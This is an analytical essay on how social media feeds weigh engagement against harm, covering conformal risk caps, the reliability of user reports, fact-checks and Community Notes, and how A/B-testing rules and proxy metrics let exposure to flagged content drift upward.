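The goal can also be a minimum amount of something good. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) required every user to see at least some of every type of tweet, and measured engagement by retweets. Their model used the follower network and retweeting habits of 7,284 Twitter users who had posted about abortion in 2016. Giving up 5% of engagement achieved about 12% of the diversity that equal shares of every type would guarantee, and giving up 10% achieved about 28%. The paper presents these figures as options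 for a policy-maker.

How much engagement a platform loses under a cap depends on the shape of the front. Cunningham shows that if the engaging posts are also the good ones, the front is tight and the choice of weights hardly matters, but if they tend to be the bad ones, outcomes vary a great deal with the weights. A better classifier stretches the front because it separates posts that a weaker one would score alike. The front can also move over time. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models users whose taste for harmful content changes with what the system recommends. On partly simulated film data, the paper's policies produced more clicks and less harm than simpler ones. A front calculated from users' current tastes may therefore misstate how much engagement a cap loses in the long run.

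### Conformal risk control

The calculations so far assume that h is correct. If a classifier underestimates harm, the predicted total can stay within the cap while the actual total exceeds it. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, addresses this by setting a cutoff based on what users actually flagged.

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, applied it to short videos on Kuaishou. The system gives every video a score and recommends only those above a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, it takes n users whom it has held back from training and calculates R, the average share of their recommendations that they flagged. It then picks the lowest cutoff for which

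n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable share. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags everything. With 999 held-back users and an α of 2%, R can be at most about 1.9%. The expected share for a new user is then no more than 2%, however bad the scores are, provided that new users resemble the held-back ones.

If the scores are inaccurate, the system has to discard more good videos along with the unwanted ones to meet the guarantee, and it may not have enough left to fill the feed. In the five-post example, a cap of zero leaves only D and E for three places. De Toni and colleagues fill such gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. In their tests, unwanted videos fell by at least the target amount with all four scoring models. Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced the quality of the ranking. Replacing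 them reduced it less, though both methods lost some relevant new videos. Users sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing, so the guarantee failed until the system left out repeats that the user had skipped the first time.

The method can cap anything the company has measured, but in this study it capped videos that viewers flagged for themselves. More than 95% of users flagged at most one video in a hundred, even though the study included only people who had flagged something. Like X's report term, this cap protects viewers but does not protect the football referee.

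*Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that can allow a change more often using the same data. It starts with an existing list and a proposed change, and calculates how often the system can use the change without exceeding a budget for how much worse it makes users' lists. Suppose there are two held-back users and a budget of 0.4. If the change causes one user the maximum loss and the other none, the method allows it 60% of the time. If it causes each user half the maximum loss, the method allows it 70% of the time, while a simpler calculation would still give 60%. Across six datasets, average usefulness rose by about 0.010, to 0.183, and average loss rose from 0.0111 to 0.0125, within the budget of 0.02.

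Both guarantees hold on average, not for every user, so harm can still be very unevenly distributed. Suppose half the users find A and C twice as engaging as everyone else does. With a common μ of 10, the feed shows those users A, B and C and shows everyone else B, D and E. Average harm is 0.65, which meets the cap of 0.7, but only the people most drawn to A and C see them. A separate cap for each user would prevent this, but μ would have to exceed 20 for the users drawn to A and C.

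### Learning how to combine the goals

Some companies train a model to combine the predictions rather than choosing a fixed weight for each. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmonRank, which Kuaishou uses for live shopping videos. It merges predictions that a user will buy, comment, follow, like or watch for a long time into one score, in a way that varies from user to user. For each action, training rewards the model for ranking videos that led to the action above videos that didn't.

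In a five-day A/B test against the previous system, purchases rose by 2.6%, comments by 3.0%, likes by 1.7%, follows by 0.5% and watch time by 0.3%. Since all five measures improved, the old system can't have been on the Pareto front, and better engineering was enough to bring the feed closer to it. People still had to decide how much each goal counted in training. Xia and colleagues weighted all five goals equally for their main comparisons and varied the weights to draw trade-off curves.

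All five goals are purchases or forms of engagement. A harm goal could be added, but the model would need examples of harm to learn from, and these are scarce. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched 32,604 films with 137 content warnings that volunteers vote on, such as whether a parent dies. Nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning.

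### What the cap counts, and who keeps it

If a system treats a missing label as zero harm, the cap may increase exposure to harm that nobody has measured. Suppose D is a cruel post in a language the classifier can't process. Its recorded harm is 0, and it enters the feed because the cap has removed C.

A classifier can also be right on average and useless for enforcing the cap. The five posts have an average harm of 0.24. If a classifier predicted 0.24 for each post, every possible feed would have a predicted harm of 0.72 and pass a cap of 0.75, including the feed of A, B and C, whose actual harm is 1.2. The ranking would then depend only on engagement, which in this example favours the harmful posts.

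Someone also has to set the cap and keep to it. Cunningham writes that companies' internal goals and guardrails are "always flexible", and he thinks a steady exchange rate describes what companies value better than a fixed limit does, at least for the small changes they usually make. That may be true of value to the company, but a limit makes more sense where harm to others rises steeply past some point. This might happen if so many households believed the recycling rumour that the council stopped the collection.

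Unless a law fixes the cap, the managers who set it can also raise it, and they may face pressure to do so when the company judges itself by engagement. They can see from the multiplier how much engagement they would gain. In the five-post example, raising the cap from 0.7 to 1.2 adds 2 units of engagement and returns post C to the feed, which still meets the new cap.

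## How reliable are user reports, fact-checks and crowd notes as ranking signals?

A penalty or a cap can only act on harm that somebody has flagged or that a model has learned to predict from flags. Flags can mislead a ranking system if they mark the wrong posts, are easy to fake, or are too rare to predict well. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, name three corresponding properties of a signal. *Value-faithfulness* is how well it separates content people value from content they don't, *strategy-robustness* is how hard it is to manipulate, and *noisiness* is how much error there is in predicting it.

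### The model behind the three properties

In the model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has made an item that the user would value more on reflection. For each behaviour, such as a click or a like, the system predicts

prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias covers the user's reasons for engaging other than value. Effort is what the producer does to attract the behaviour without improving the item, such as writing a clickbait title. A behaviour's value-faithfulness, VF, is the average gap between its predictions for the better and the worse item when neither producer makes an effort. The weights that most often put the better item first are

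weightⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / varianceⱼ

Suppose the gap between good and bad items is 0.2 for predicted dislikes and 0.1 for predicted likes, but the variance of the predictions is 0.04 for dislikes and 0.01 for likes. Dividing the gap by the variance gives 5 for dislikes and 10 for likes, so likes should get twice the weight.

Manipulation does not harm the user in this model. Both producers face the same costs, so they make the same effort and the order stays the same. Only the producers lose, because their effort is wasted, and they do better when the system favours signals that are hard to manipulate. This result doesn't apply to flags. When twenty people report a rival's post, nobody makes an equal effort to counter them, so the order changes and viewers are affected too.

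Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017. They counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. Weights that allowed for noise gave users more value, by this measure, than weights based on value-faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook used at the time. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the weights weren't chosen for either purpose. This is encouraging, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, because a false story that delights its readers would also collect many "loves". For flags meant to protect other people, the "value" in the formula should measure harm to those people.

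### User reports

User reports are noisy mainly because they are rare. Explicit signals such as dislikes and comments make up about 0.3% of interactions on Tencent News, a Chinese news and video service, according to *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* by Chen, Chen and colleagues.

If 0.05% of viewers report a post, the rate assumed earlier for the recycling rumour, 10,000 viewings produce about five reports, though chance alone will often make that three or seven. If 4% of viewers like the post, the same viewings produce about 400 likes, give or take 20. Measuring the report rate with the same relative precision as the like rate would take more than 80 times as many viewings. A model can reduce the error by learning from similar posts, but a new kind of harm has few of them. X's weight of −234 on reports also magnifies any error that remains. Overestimating the chance of a report by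 0.02 percentage points lowers a post's score by 0.047 points, nearly as much as all its predicted likes added to the bin schedule's score.

Reports are also easy to manipulate because they are rare. If a post would normally get five reports, twenty people acting together can multiply its report rate by five. X's rule of counting only reactions from the home feed doesn't stop group members from following the target and waiting for the next post to appear there. A platform could give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports moderators upheld, but then a new user's report would count for little, even if that user were the victim.

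Honest reports can also be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected about 1,000 cases in which users explained why they disliked a video. One user complained that a video of people barbecuing rabbits was cruel. Another objected to a sketch in which a child verbally abuses a police officer, saying it would teach children to curse. The second complaint is about harm to others, so viewers do sometimes flag on other people's behalf. But the study puts negative events, vulgar content and conflict with the user's values in a single category. A ranking system that receives only the button press can't separate them either, so a report from someone who dislikes a post's politics can look the same as one from someone who has spotted a threat.

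For harm to others, reports are therefore better used to decide what a moderator should look at than to set a penalty directly.

### Fact-checks

A professional fact-check is much easier to interpret than a user report, because a named organisation examines a specific claim, documents its evidence and publishes a conclusion that the person who posted the claim can contest. An organised group can't change the rating by reporting the post many times.

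Measuring fact-checkers' accuracy directly requires an independent standard of truth, so researchers often compare fact-checkers with other reviewers instead. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professionals' accuracy, and another in which fact-checkers and crowd notes agreed far more often than they disagreed. The agreement with notes is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because professional fact-checks are among the sources that notes cite most often.

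A bigger problem is that fact-checks are slow. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a misleading story first appeared, according to research Laprevotte cites. By then, most people who will see the original post have seen it. A late rating can still help with later copies, because people post false stories again.

Fact-checkers also leave much content unrated. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains that Meta's fact-checking partners concentrate on timely, trending and consequential claims, and that Meta exempts opinion and politicians' speech. The mocking clip of the football referee is genuine footage, so a fact-checker has no false claim to rate.

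Even so, software can apply one rating to many posts. The Decoder reports that fact-checkers' work let Meta label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over six months. Over the same period in the US, where Meta had ended professional fact-checking in 2025, its new crowd system published about 900 notes. The gap is very large, though labels and notes aren't equivalent and the US system was just starting.

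### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, which X built and Meta has adapted, lets volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes. To decide which notes to publish, the system looks for ones that appeal to people who usually disagree, so a simple majority isn't enough.

1. Each rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0.
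2. A model tries to reproduce all the ratings with the formula r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ. Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful note n seems to people in general.
3. The remaining term captures taking sides. The model places each rater at a point fᵤ on a line and each note at a point fₙ. A rater and a note on the same side of zero produce a higher rating, and opposite sides produce a lower one. Nobody tells the model what the line means, because it works out the positions from past ratings.
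4. The main version publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.
5. The system recalculates the scores every hour as ratings come in, so a note can appear and disappear until its status locks two weeks after someone wrote it.

To see why popularity isn't enough, suppose 90 raters are at +1 and 10 are at −1, and that μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for all of them.

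| | One-sided note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 90 | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings from the 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The shared note passes. The one-sided note has a higher average, but the model attributes much of its support to the raters' side and gives it an iₙ of only 0.2.

These figures leave out a penalty that pulls scores toward zero when ratings are few. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The shared note would reach 0.40 only after 36 ratings of the same quality, because 0.5 × 36/(36 + 9) = 0.40. The penalty protects against publishing a note because a few early raters liked it, but a good note can also fail because too few people rate it. In late 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

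### How many notes appear, and when

Most crowd notes are never published. An analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written on X up to March 2025 went unpublished. The rate has hardly changed since. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written on X between November 2025 and August 2026, of which 91,670, or 10.7%, were published. On Meta's services, the published share was 6% in September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*.

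Many unpublished notes should stay unpublished, but some accurate ones also never appear. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note on 74% of those posts. A shortage of raters explains part of this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) gives ten ratings as the effective minimum for publication, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. AI programs have been able to propose notes on X since 2025, which gives the same raters more notes to rate.

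*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than others.

Notes that do appear usually arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours on X, while an average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. One remedy is to reuse a note when its claim reappears. Of 340 claims that had received notes on X, the study found 140 on the social network Bluesky. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready, so Bluesky could have labelled them immediately. The study's automatic matcher was right about 73% of the time, which is promising for suggesting notes to a human reviewer but not accurate enough for demoting posts.

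### What a note does to a post

Laprevotte cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 that found notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Other work seems to contradict them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team estimated a 61% reduction in spread but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Timing can explain much of the difference. If reposting halves every 6.25 hours, only about 13% of a post's reposts are still to come after 18.1 hours. In earlier studies, about 20% of engagement was still to come when a note appeared. Halving what remains lowers the post's total by only 7% to 10%, and most misleading posts never get a note. Notes can therefore work well on the people who see them but barely change the total spread of false claims.

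Users who receive crowd notes don't seem to post misleading content less often afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts carried a visible note with users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown.

A published note does not lower a post's ranking on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states that a note won't affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. A fact-checker's "false" rating can lead to demotion where Meta still uses such ratings. An older source, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), states that X doesn't automatically reduce a noted post's reach either. The ranking sum that X published in August 2026 has no term for notes, but X hasn't disclosed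 enough about its separate labelling system for outsiders to rule out an effect there.

A note may still raise or lower a post's ranking by changing how readers respond. Notes discourage reposts, but the same 2025 review reports that they also provoke more angry and disgusted replies. X weights a reply five times as heavily as a repost. If a note on the recycling rumour lowered the chance of a repost from 2% to 1% and raised the chance of a reply from 6% to 7%, the rumour would lose 0.01 points from reposts and gain 0.05 from replies.

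A platform could fix this by penalizing posts that carry notes, but people would then have more to gain by manipulating the notes. Laprevotte tested a rule that would publish a note if its ratings were stronger than those of several notes X had already published. In simulations, adding this rule to X's present system cut the share of targeted notes that a single established account could block from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it also raised the share of chosen notes that five accounts working together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. A wrongly published note does more damage if it also hides the post.

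Volunteers on X can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but the platform doesn't display such notes, as *Fact-check?* (2026) explains. A post without a visible note may be true, false or unexamined, so a ranking system shouldn't treat the absence of a note as a sign of quality.

### Learning from a rare signal

Even when a flag covers few posts, a system can use it to learn how to interpret common behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this with Twitter's notifications about other people's tweets. They treated value to the user as a hidden yes-or-no fact and chose one explicit signal, the "See less often" button, as an *anchor variable*. They assumed that users never press it on notifications they value.

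Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted and users press the button on 2% of those. If users press it on 0.4% of the notifications they linger over, then 0.4/2, or one in five, of those was unwanted, so a notification that someone lingers over has an 80% chance of being valuable. The system can now learn from every notification someone lingers over, although hardly anyone presses the button.

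This simple calculation assumes that lingering doesn't itself make people more likely to press the button. The equivalent assumption was wrong for clicks, because people often open a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often". A model without this effect gave only a 32% chance that a user valued a clicked notification, below the 50% assumed for notifications in general. With the effect included, the probability was 65% for a click, 93% for a reply, 95% for a like and 96% for a retweet.

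The method replaces hand-picked weights with assumptions, some of them debatable. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that none of the notifications sent at random had value but that half of those chosen by an algorithm did. According to the model, users also valued every tweet they quoted, although people often quote a tweet to ridicule it.

A platform could use a fact-checker's "false" rating as the anchor and learn which common behaviours tend to accompany false posts. This can work even if the anchor misses most false posts, because the method mainly depends on flags being reliable when they do appear. It works badly if people flag posts for unrelated reasons. If half the reports come from an author's political opponents, the model will learn to treat behaviour typical of opponents, such as angry replies, as evidence of harm.

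### Are flags politically biased?

People flag political opponents' posts more often than their own side's. Research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that Community Notes contributors were more likely to write negative notes on opponents' posts and to rate opponents' notes unhelpful. Critics conclude that penalizing posts because users flagged them punishes people for their opinions.

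An unequal number of flags doesn't prove bias by itself, because one side may have posted more false claims during the period. A better test is whether people from both sides would accept the same flag, which Community Notes checks before publishing a note. The published notes are fairly reliable. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, which avoids relying on people who sought out the topic. In Laprevotte's data, about 91% of these contributors' ratings of published notes were favourable. In another study he cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, though few political disputes have such clear evidence.

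The same test could improve user reports. Five reports from people who rarely agree would count for more than twenty from people who always report the same authors.

Even when both sides agree on every flag, the flags as a whole can be unfair to one party. Suppose each party's supporters post 1,000 false claims, and volunteers write notes on 300 from one party's supporters and 100 from the other's. Even if every note were accurate and won support from both sides, the first party's supporters would receive three times as many penalties for the same conduct. To detect this, a platform would have to check a random sample of unflagged posts.

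Columbia Journalism Review reports that crowd-note systems also fail to address misinformation on divisive topics because they require agreement. And agreement can be wrong. The model represents disagreement along a single line, which might reflect party politics or, in an example an expert gave the Oversight Board, support for a particular football star. Two parties that disagree about taxes may share a false belief about a small religious minority, and their agreement would help publish a misleading note against it. The Board recommends extreme caution in countries where a single line can't describe the divisions that lead to violence.

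### Harms that no flag catches

Some harmful posts, such as the referee's clip, may go unflagged because nobody who could flag them objects. Meta also doesn't allow notes on advertisements, private posts or messages.

Repetition is harder to deal with, because no single post is at fault. Suppose a teenager watches a video about skipping breakfast. The advice is legal, arguably true and harmless to most people, so neither a fact-checker nor a fair-minded rater would find anything to correct. Forty such videos a day for a month might contribute to an eating disorder. But if each video's predicted harm is zero, so is the total, and the feed passes any cap on predicted harm. The teenager could press "not interested" on the fortieth video, but the flag would attach to that video, which is no worse than the first. To catch the harm, a platform would have to measure what happens to people over weeks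 and penalise a post according to what the viewer has already seen.

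## Why might a penalty weaken when engagement is the reported metric?

A penalty can lose much of its effect without anyone deciding to weaken it. Engineers change a feed's ranking often, mostly for reasons unrelated to harm. They retrain a model, add a signal or give newer videos a small boost, then run an A/B test. Under a common rule, they ship the change to all users if the headline metric rises and no guardrail gets visibly worse. A guardrail is a metric the team has agreed not to worsen, such as the crash rate or views of flagged content.

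Cunningham quotes two companies on how they use such tests. Netflix engineers wrote in 2015 that they judged algorithms by their effects on viewing time and cancellations. YouTube engineers wrote in 2016 that they constantly adjusted their ranking formula based on the results of live tests.

### Twenty changes that each look harmless

Suppose a team ships 20 changes in a year, and each raises engagement by 0.5% and exposure to flagged content by 1%. Each test compares a group of users with the change to a group without it, and each group views 5 million posts. Users engage with one post in ten, and one post in 1,000 is flagged.

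| | Engagement | Views of flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Count in each group | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Typical chance difference between groups | 0.2% | 2% |
| True effect of one change | +0.5% | +1% |
| True effect of all 20 | +10% | +22% |

The team will usually notice the gain in engagement, because it is more than twice the typical chance difference. The 50 extra views of flagged content are hard to distinguish from chance, and only one or two of the 20 tests would find a significant increase by the usual statistical standard. The team can truthfully report that almost every launch showed no significant harm. By the end of the year, engagement has risen by about 10% (1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105) and exposure to flagged content by about 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22), although nobody has changed λ.

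If views of harmful posts rise by 21% while total views rise by 10%, prevalence, the harmful share of all views, rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. A company that tracks prevalence would therefore see only about half of the increase in harmful views.

If a safety engineer then proposes reversing one of the changes, and the test shows a clear loss of engagement and no significant benefit, the proposal fails under the same rule. The ranking therefore drifts toward more exposure even if everyone at the company would prefer less.

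Larger tests are only a partial solution. Detecting a 1% rise in exposure four times out of five would take about 30 times as many views. A platform with billions of users can manage that, but it also pursues much smaller gains. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company's largest single ranking improvement for Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. She also said AI agents now help test ranking changes, which could mean more launches each year.

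Real effects wouldn't add up this neatly, because two changes may promote the same posts and some changes reduce exposure. The drift requires only that changes which raise engagement also tend to raise exposure, which is likely where flagged posts are more engaging than others.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They modelled an employee who divides effort between tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

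In this model, a bonus for one task increases effort on that task but takes effort away from the others. If the employer needs both tasks done and can measure only one, it may be best to pay no bonus, because an employee on a flat salary will do some of each.

The result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort and on the employee being willing to do some work without a bonus. Both conditions fit a ranking team fairly well, since engineers have limited time and most of them presumably don't want to promote abuse. The tasks compete even more directly than in the model, because a single launch can raise both engagement and exposure to abuse.

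Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the employer loses out when employees neglect the unmeasured task. A school does lose out when its pupils stop being curious. It is less clear that a company loses out when its feed promotes the clip of the football referee, because the company gains the views and the harm falls on the referee. If the company doesn't mind that harm, a bonus for engagement rewards employees for doing what the company wants.

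### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually say, more broadly, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

This is only a rule of thumb, and it can't be used to predict how quickly a measure will become unreliable. It applies where somebody can change the measure without changing what it stood for, which authors on a feed can do easily. Replies were a reasonable sign of interest until people began writing posts specifically to attract them. X now tries to label such posts.

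Selection can also distort a measure, even if nobody games it. In the example above, some tests overstate the gain in engagement by chance and others understate it, and those that overstate it are more likely to pass. The changes that ship will appear to add about 0.58% each, although they add 0.5%. Over 20 launches, the team would report a gain of about 12% instead of 10%.

Cunningham describes platforms that demote certain patterns of sharing because they correlate with misinformation or hate speech, partly to avoid appearing to judge the content itself. Such a penalty can weaken once authors work out the pattern, because they can avoid it and keep posting the same things.

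### Optimising a proxy that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes more exactly what happens when a system optimises only some of the things people value. Its example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Each has a score, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. The paper models the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squared scores at 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the system optimises a proxy that includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

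The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and the assumption that nothing can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

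Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the feed starts with very little revenue or engagement quality. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy takes away more in diversity and well-being than it adds in revenue and engagement quality. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so a team that watches only the proxy sees no sign of the loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles down, everything missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue. They also prove that overall value can fall without limit if the missing things can get bad enough and good outcomes never involve extreme amounts of anything.

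These theorems fit a feed only in part.

- They assume that gaining more of one thing means having less of another. That holds for a feed on the Pareto front, but Kuaishou's HarmonRank improved five measures at once because the old system wasn't there yet.
- They assume that the system optimises a fixed proxy all the way to its maximum. Companies change their weights often, and the paper itself shows that updating the proxy at intervals can, in theory, keep overall value rising.
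- They assume that the proxy leaves some things out completely. Flagged content already has a penalty, so the theorems apply better to harms that nobody flags, such as the teenager's forty videos a day about skipping breakfast.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model but gives the system every attribute people care about. It still finds conditions under which a proxy can exist whose highest-scoring outcome is disastrous by human standards. Adding a harm term to the formula therefore isn't enough if the term has the wrong shape or size, though the paper doesn't show that any real feed uses such a proxy.

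### Separate teams for growth and safety

Companies often give growth and safety to different teams, with one trying to raise a positive metric such as engagement and the other trying to lower a negative one such as views of rule-breaking posts. According to *What if Recommendation Algorithms Like Facebook's Grappled Directly with Bad Content?* (2021), these teams may have separate goals, models and even infrastructure, and the more important team, usually growth, can ignore the other's goals. Its author had worked at or with Google, Amazon and Pinterest but never at Facebook, so this is one practitioner's experience, not evidence about Facebook in particular.

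Suppose that in one year the growth team's 20 changes raise exposure to flagged content by 22%, while the safety team cuts it by 10%. Exposure ends up about 10% higher (1.22 × 0.9 ≈ 1.10). Both teams can still report a successful year, because each measures its work against users who don't have its changes but do have the other team's.

Holmström and Milgrom's model supports this kind of split. They found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to some employees and hard-to-measure ones to others, so that a strong bonus for the first kind of task doesn't draw effort away from the second. That makes sense if one group's work doesn't undo the other's, but in a feed both teams change the order of the same posts, so one team can undo what the other has done.

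The split can also affect what a model learns. The practitioner points out that a growth team that doesn't want to recommend rule-breaking posts might remove them from its training data. The model would then not learn to distinguish engaging posts that break the rules from those that don't. The practitioner suggests training a single model on all posts, with +1 for a post someone engaged with and −10 for a post that moderators later removed. A post with a 30% chance of engagement and a 2% chance of removal would then score 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The practitioner worries that such a model might recommend only bland posts and sharply reduce engagement. Someone would also still have to choose the size of the penalty, and the growth team would probably do so if it owned the model.

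### The case that leaders want retention

This may matter less if, as Cunningham argues, a company's leaders care more about retention than engagement and report user numbers to investors. He thinks they would even accept a large short-term loss of daily users if they were confident of having more in the long run.

This objection is right for some content. Facebook demotes copied posts, links to pages full of advertisements, and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information. All of these attract engagement, but Cunningham reports that in most cases experiments confirmed that demoting them increased long-run retention. If some of the 20 changes had promoted such posts, a manager watching retention would have a reason to reverse those changes.

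There is evidence that companies will pay for safety even when it doesn't improve a headline metric. Platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, although its effect on retention is typically closer to 0.1% or less. They do this partly from a sense of duty and partly because of pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and employees. This spending would be hard to explain if every decision followed the headline metric.

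Switching the target from engagement to retention would give a company good reason to keep its penalty on misleading headlines, but it wouldn't protect the referee. By Cunningham's own account, demoting abuse often reduces retention too, so the company would still have a reason to weaken its penalty on abuse.

Engagement also has some value to leaders in its own right. When one person likes or replies to a post, the platform becomes more rewarding for others, and an ordinary A/B test misses much of that benefit. Cunningham writes that platforms are therefore generally willing to accept a small enough measured loss of retention in return for more engagement.

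### What companies told investors in 2026

The formal reports mostly support Cunningham's account. The operating figures that Meta (2026) highlighted for April to June include daily active people, ad impressions and the average price per ad, but not time spent. The number of people using at least one of its apps each day was 3.60 billion in June and averaged 3.64 billion in the third quarter, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped 10 million*.

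Meta's executives told investors more on their calls. In July, Li named two main drivers of Meta's revenue, which were delivering engaging experiences and making money from that engagement. She reported that over a year, time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage and time spent on Facebook video by 9%. In October she said that time per Instagram user had reached a record, and that the quarter's ranking launches had increased time on Reels by more than 4%, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*. These growth rates still don't give investors a total, but executives discuss engagement every quarter and present it as a cause of revenue.

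Ad impressions also partly measure engagement. Meta's impressions rose by 14% in the second quarter while daily users rose by 3%, so impressions per daily user rose by about 11%. Hutchinson's *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (2026) reports that impressions rose by 10% in the third quarter, when daily users again rose by 3%. Meta attributes the second-quarter increase to growth in engagement and users and to changes in how many ads it shows, but does not say how much each contributed.

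Pinterest's headline metric is monthly users, and it had 661 million in the third quarter. It also told investors that people in the US and Canada were searching more, creating more boards and clicking through to other sites more often (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*). Reddit has reported daily and weekly unique visitors since it listed in 2024, including those who visit without an account.

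Snap, Snapchat's parent company, now uses monthly users as its main audience metric. The Chinese-language news report *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (星島日報, 2026) put the figure at 977 million for the third quarter. Revenue and daily users both fell short of expectations, and the shares dropped by more than 10% in after-hours trading, so investors evidently still watch the daily count. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3* that growth in daily users had stalled in nearly every market. A quarter earlier, MediaPost's *Snap Q2* (2026) had reported a significant rise in engagement with Snapchat's Spotlight videos while the company struggled to add users in North America and Europe. A company in that position can't assume that more engagement will bring more users.

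Each of these numbers misses something, even about the users it counts.

| Metric | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether people were glad they spent it |
| Daily users | How long people stay, and whether they feel unable to stop |
| Monthly users | A daily user who now comes once a week |
| Ad impressions | Whether people used the app more or just saw more advertisements |

Meta's figure also combines several apps, so it can miss people leaving one of them. Someone who quits Instagram in disgust but sends a WhatsApp message every day still counts as a daily active person.

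None of the four metrics captures harm to anyone outside the app. Such harm can affect a company's accounts in other ways, but usually years later. Veiga reported that Meta's third-quarter results included a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta had shipped its earlier ranking changes long before then.

### Pairing engagement with a measure of harm

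Companies can try to correct the drift internally. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove of Intel advised managers to pair each indicator with another that measures the harm caused by pursuing the first. For a feed, that could mean releasing a change only if its effects on both engagement and exposure to flagged content are acceptable.

Nearly all of the 20 changes still pass if a team only has to show no statistically significant rise in exposure. But if it has to prove that exposure rose by less than 1%, almost every change fails in a test of that size, including safe ones.

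A better rule would count the estimated effect on exposure whether or not it is statistically significant. Each estimate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, but the errors partly cancel out. Over 20 changes the estimates would add up to about 20%, give or take 9 percentage points, which is enough to reveal the drift.

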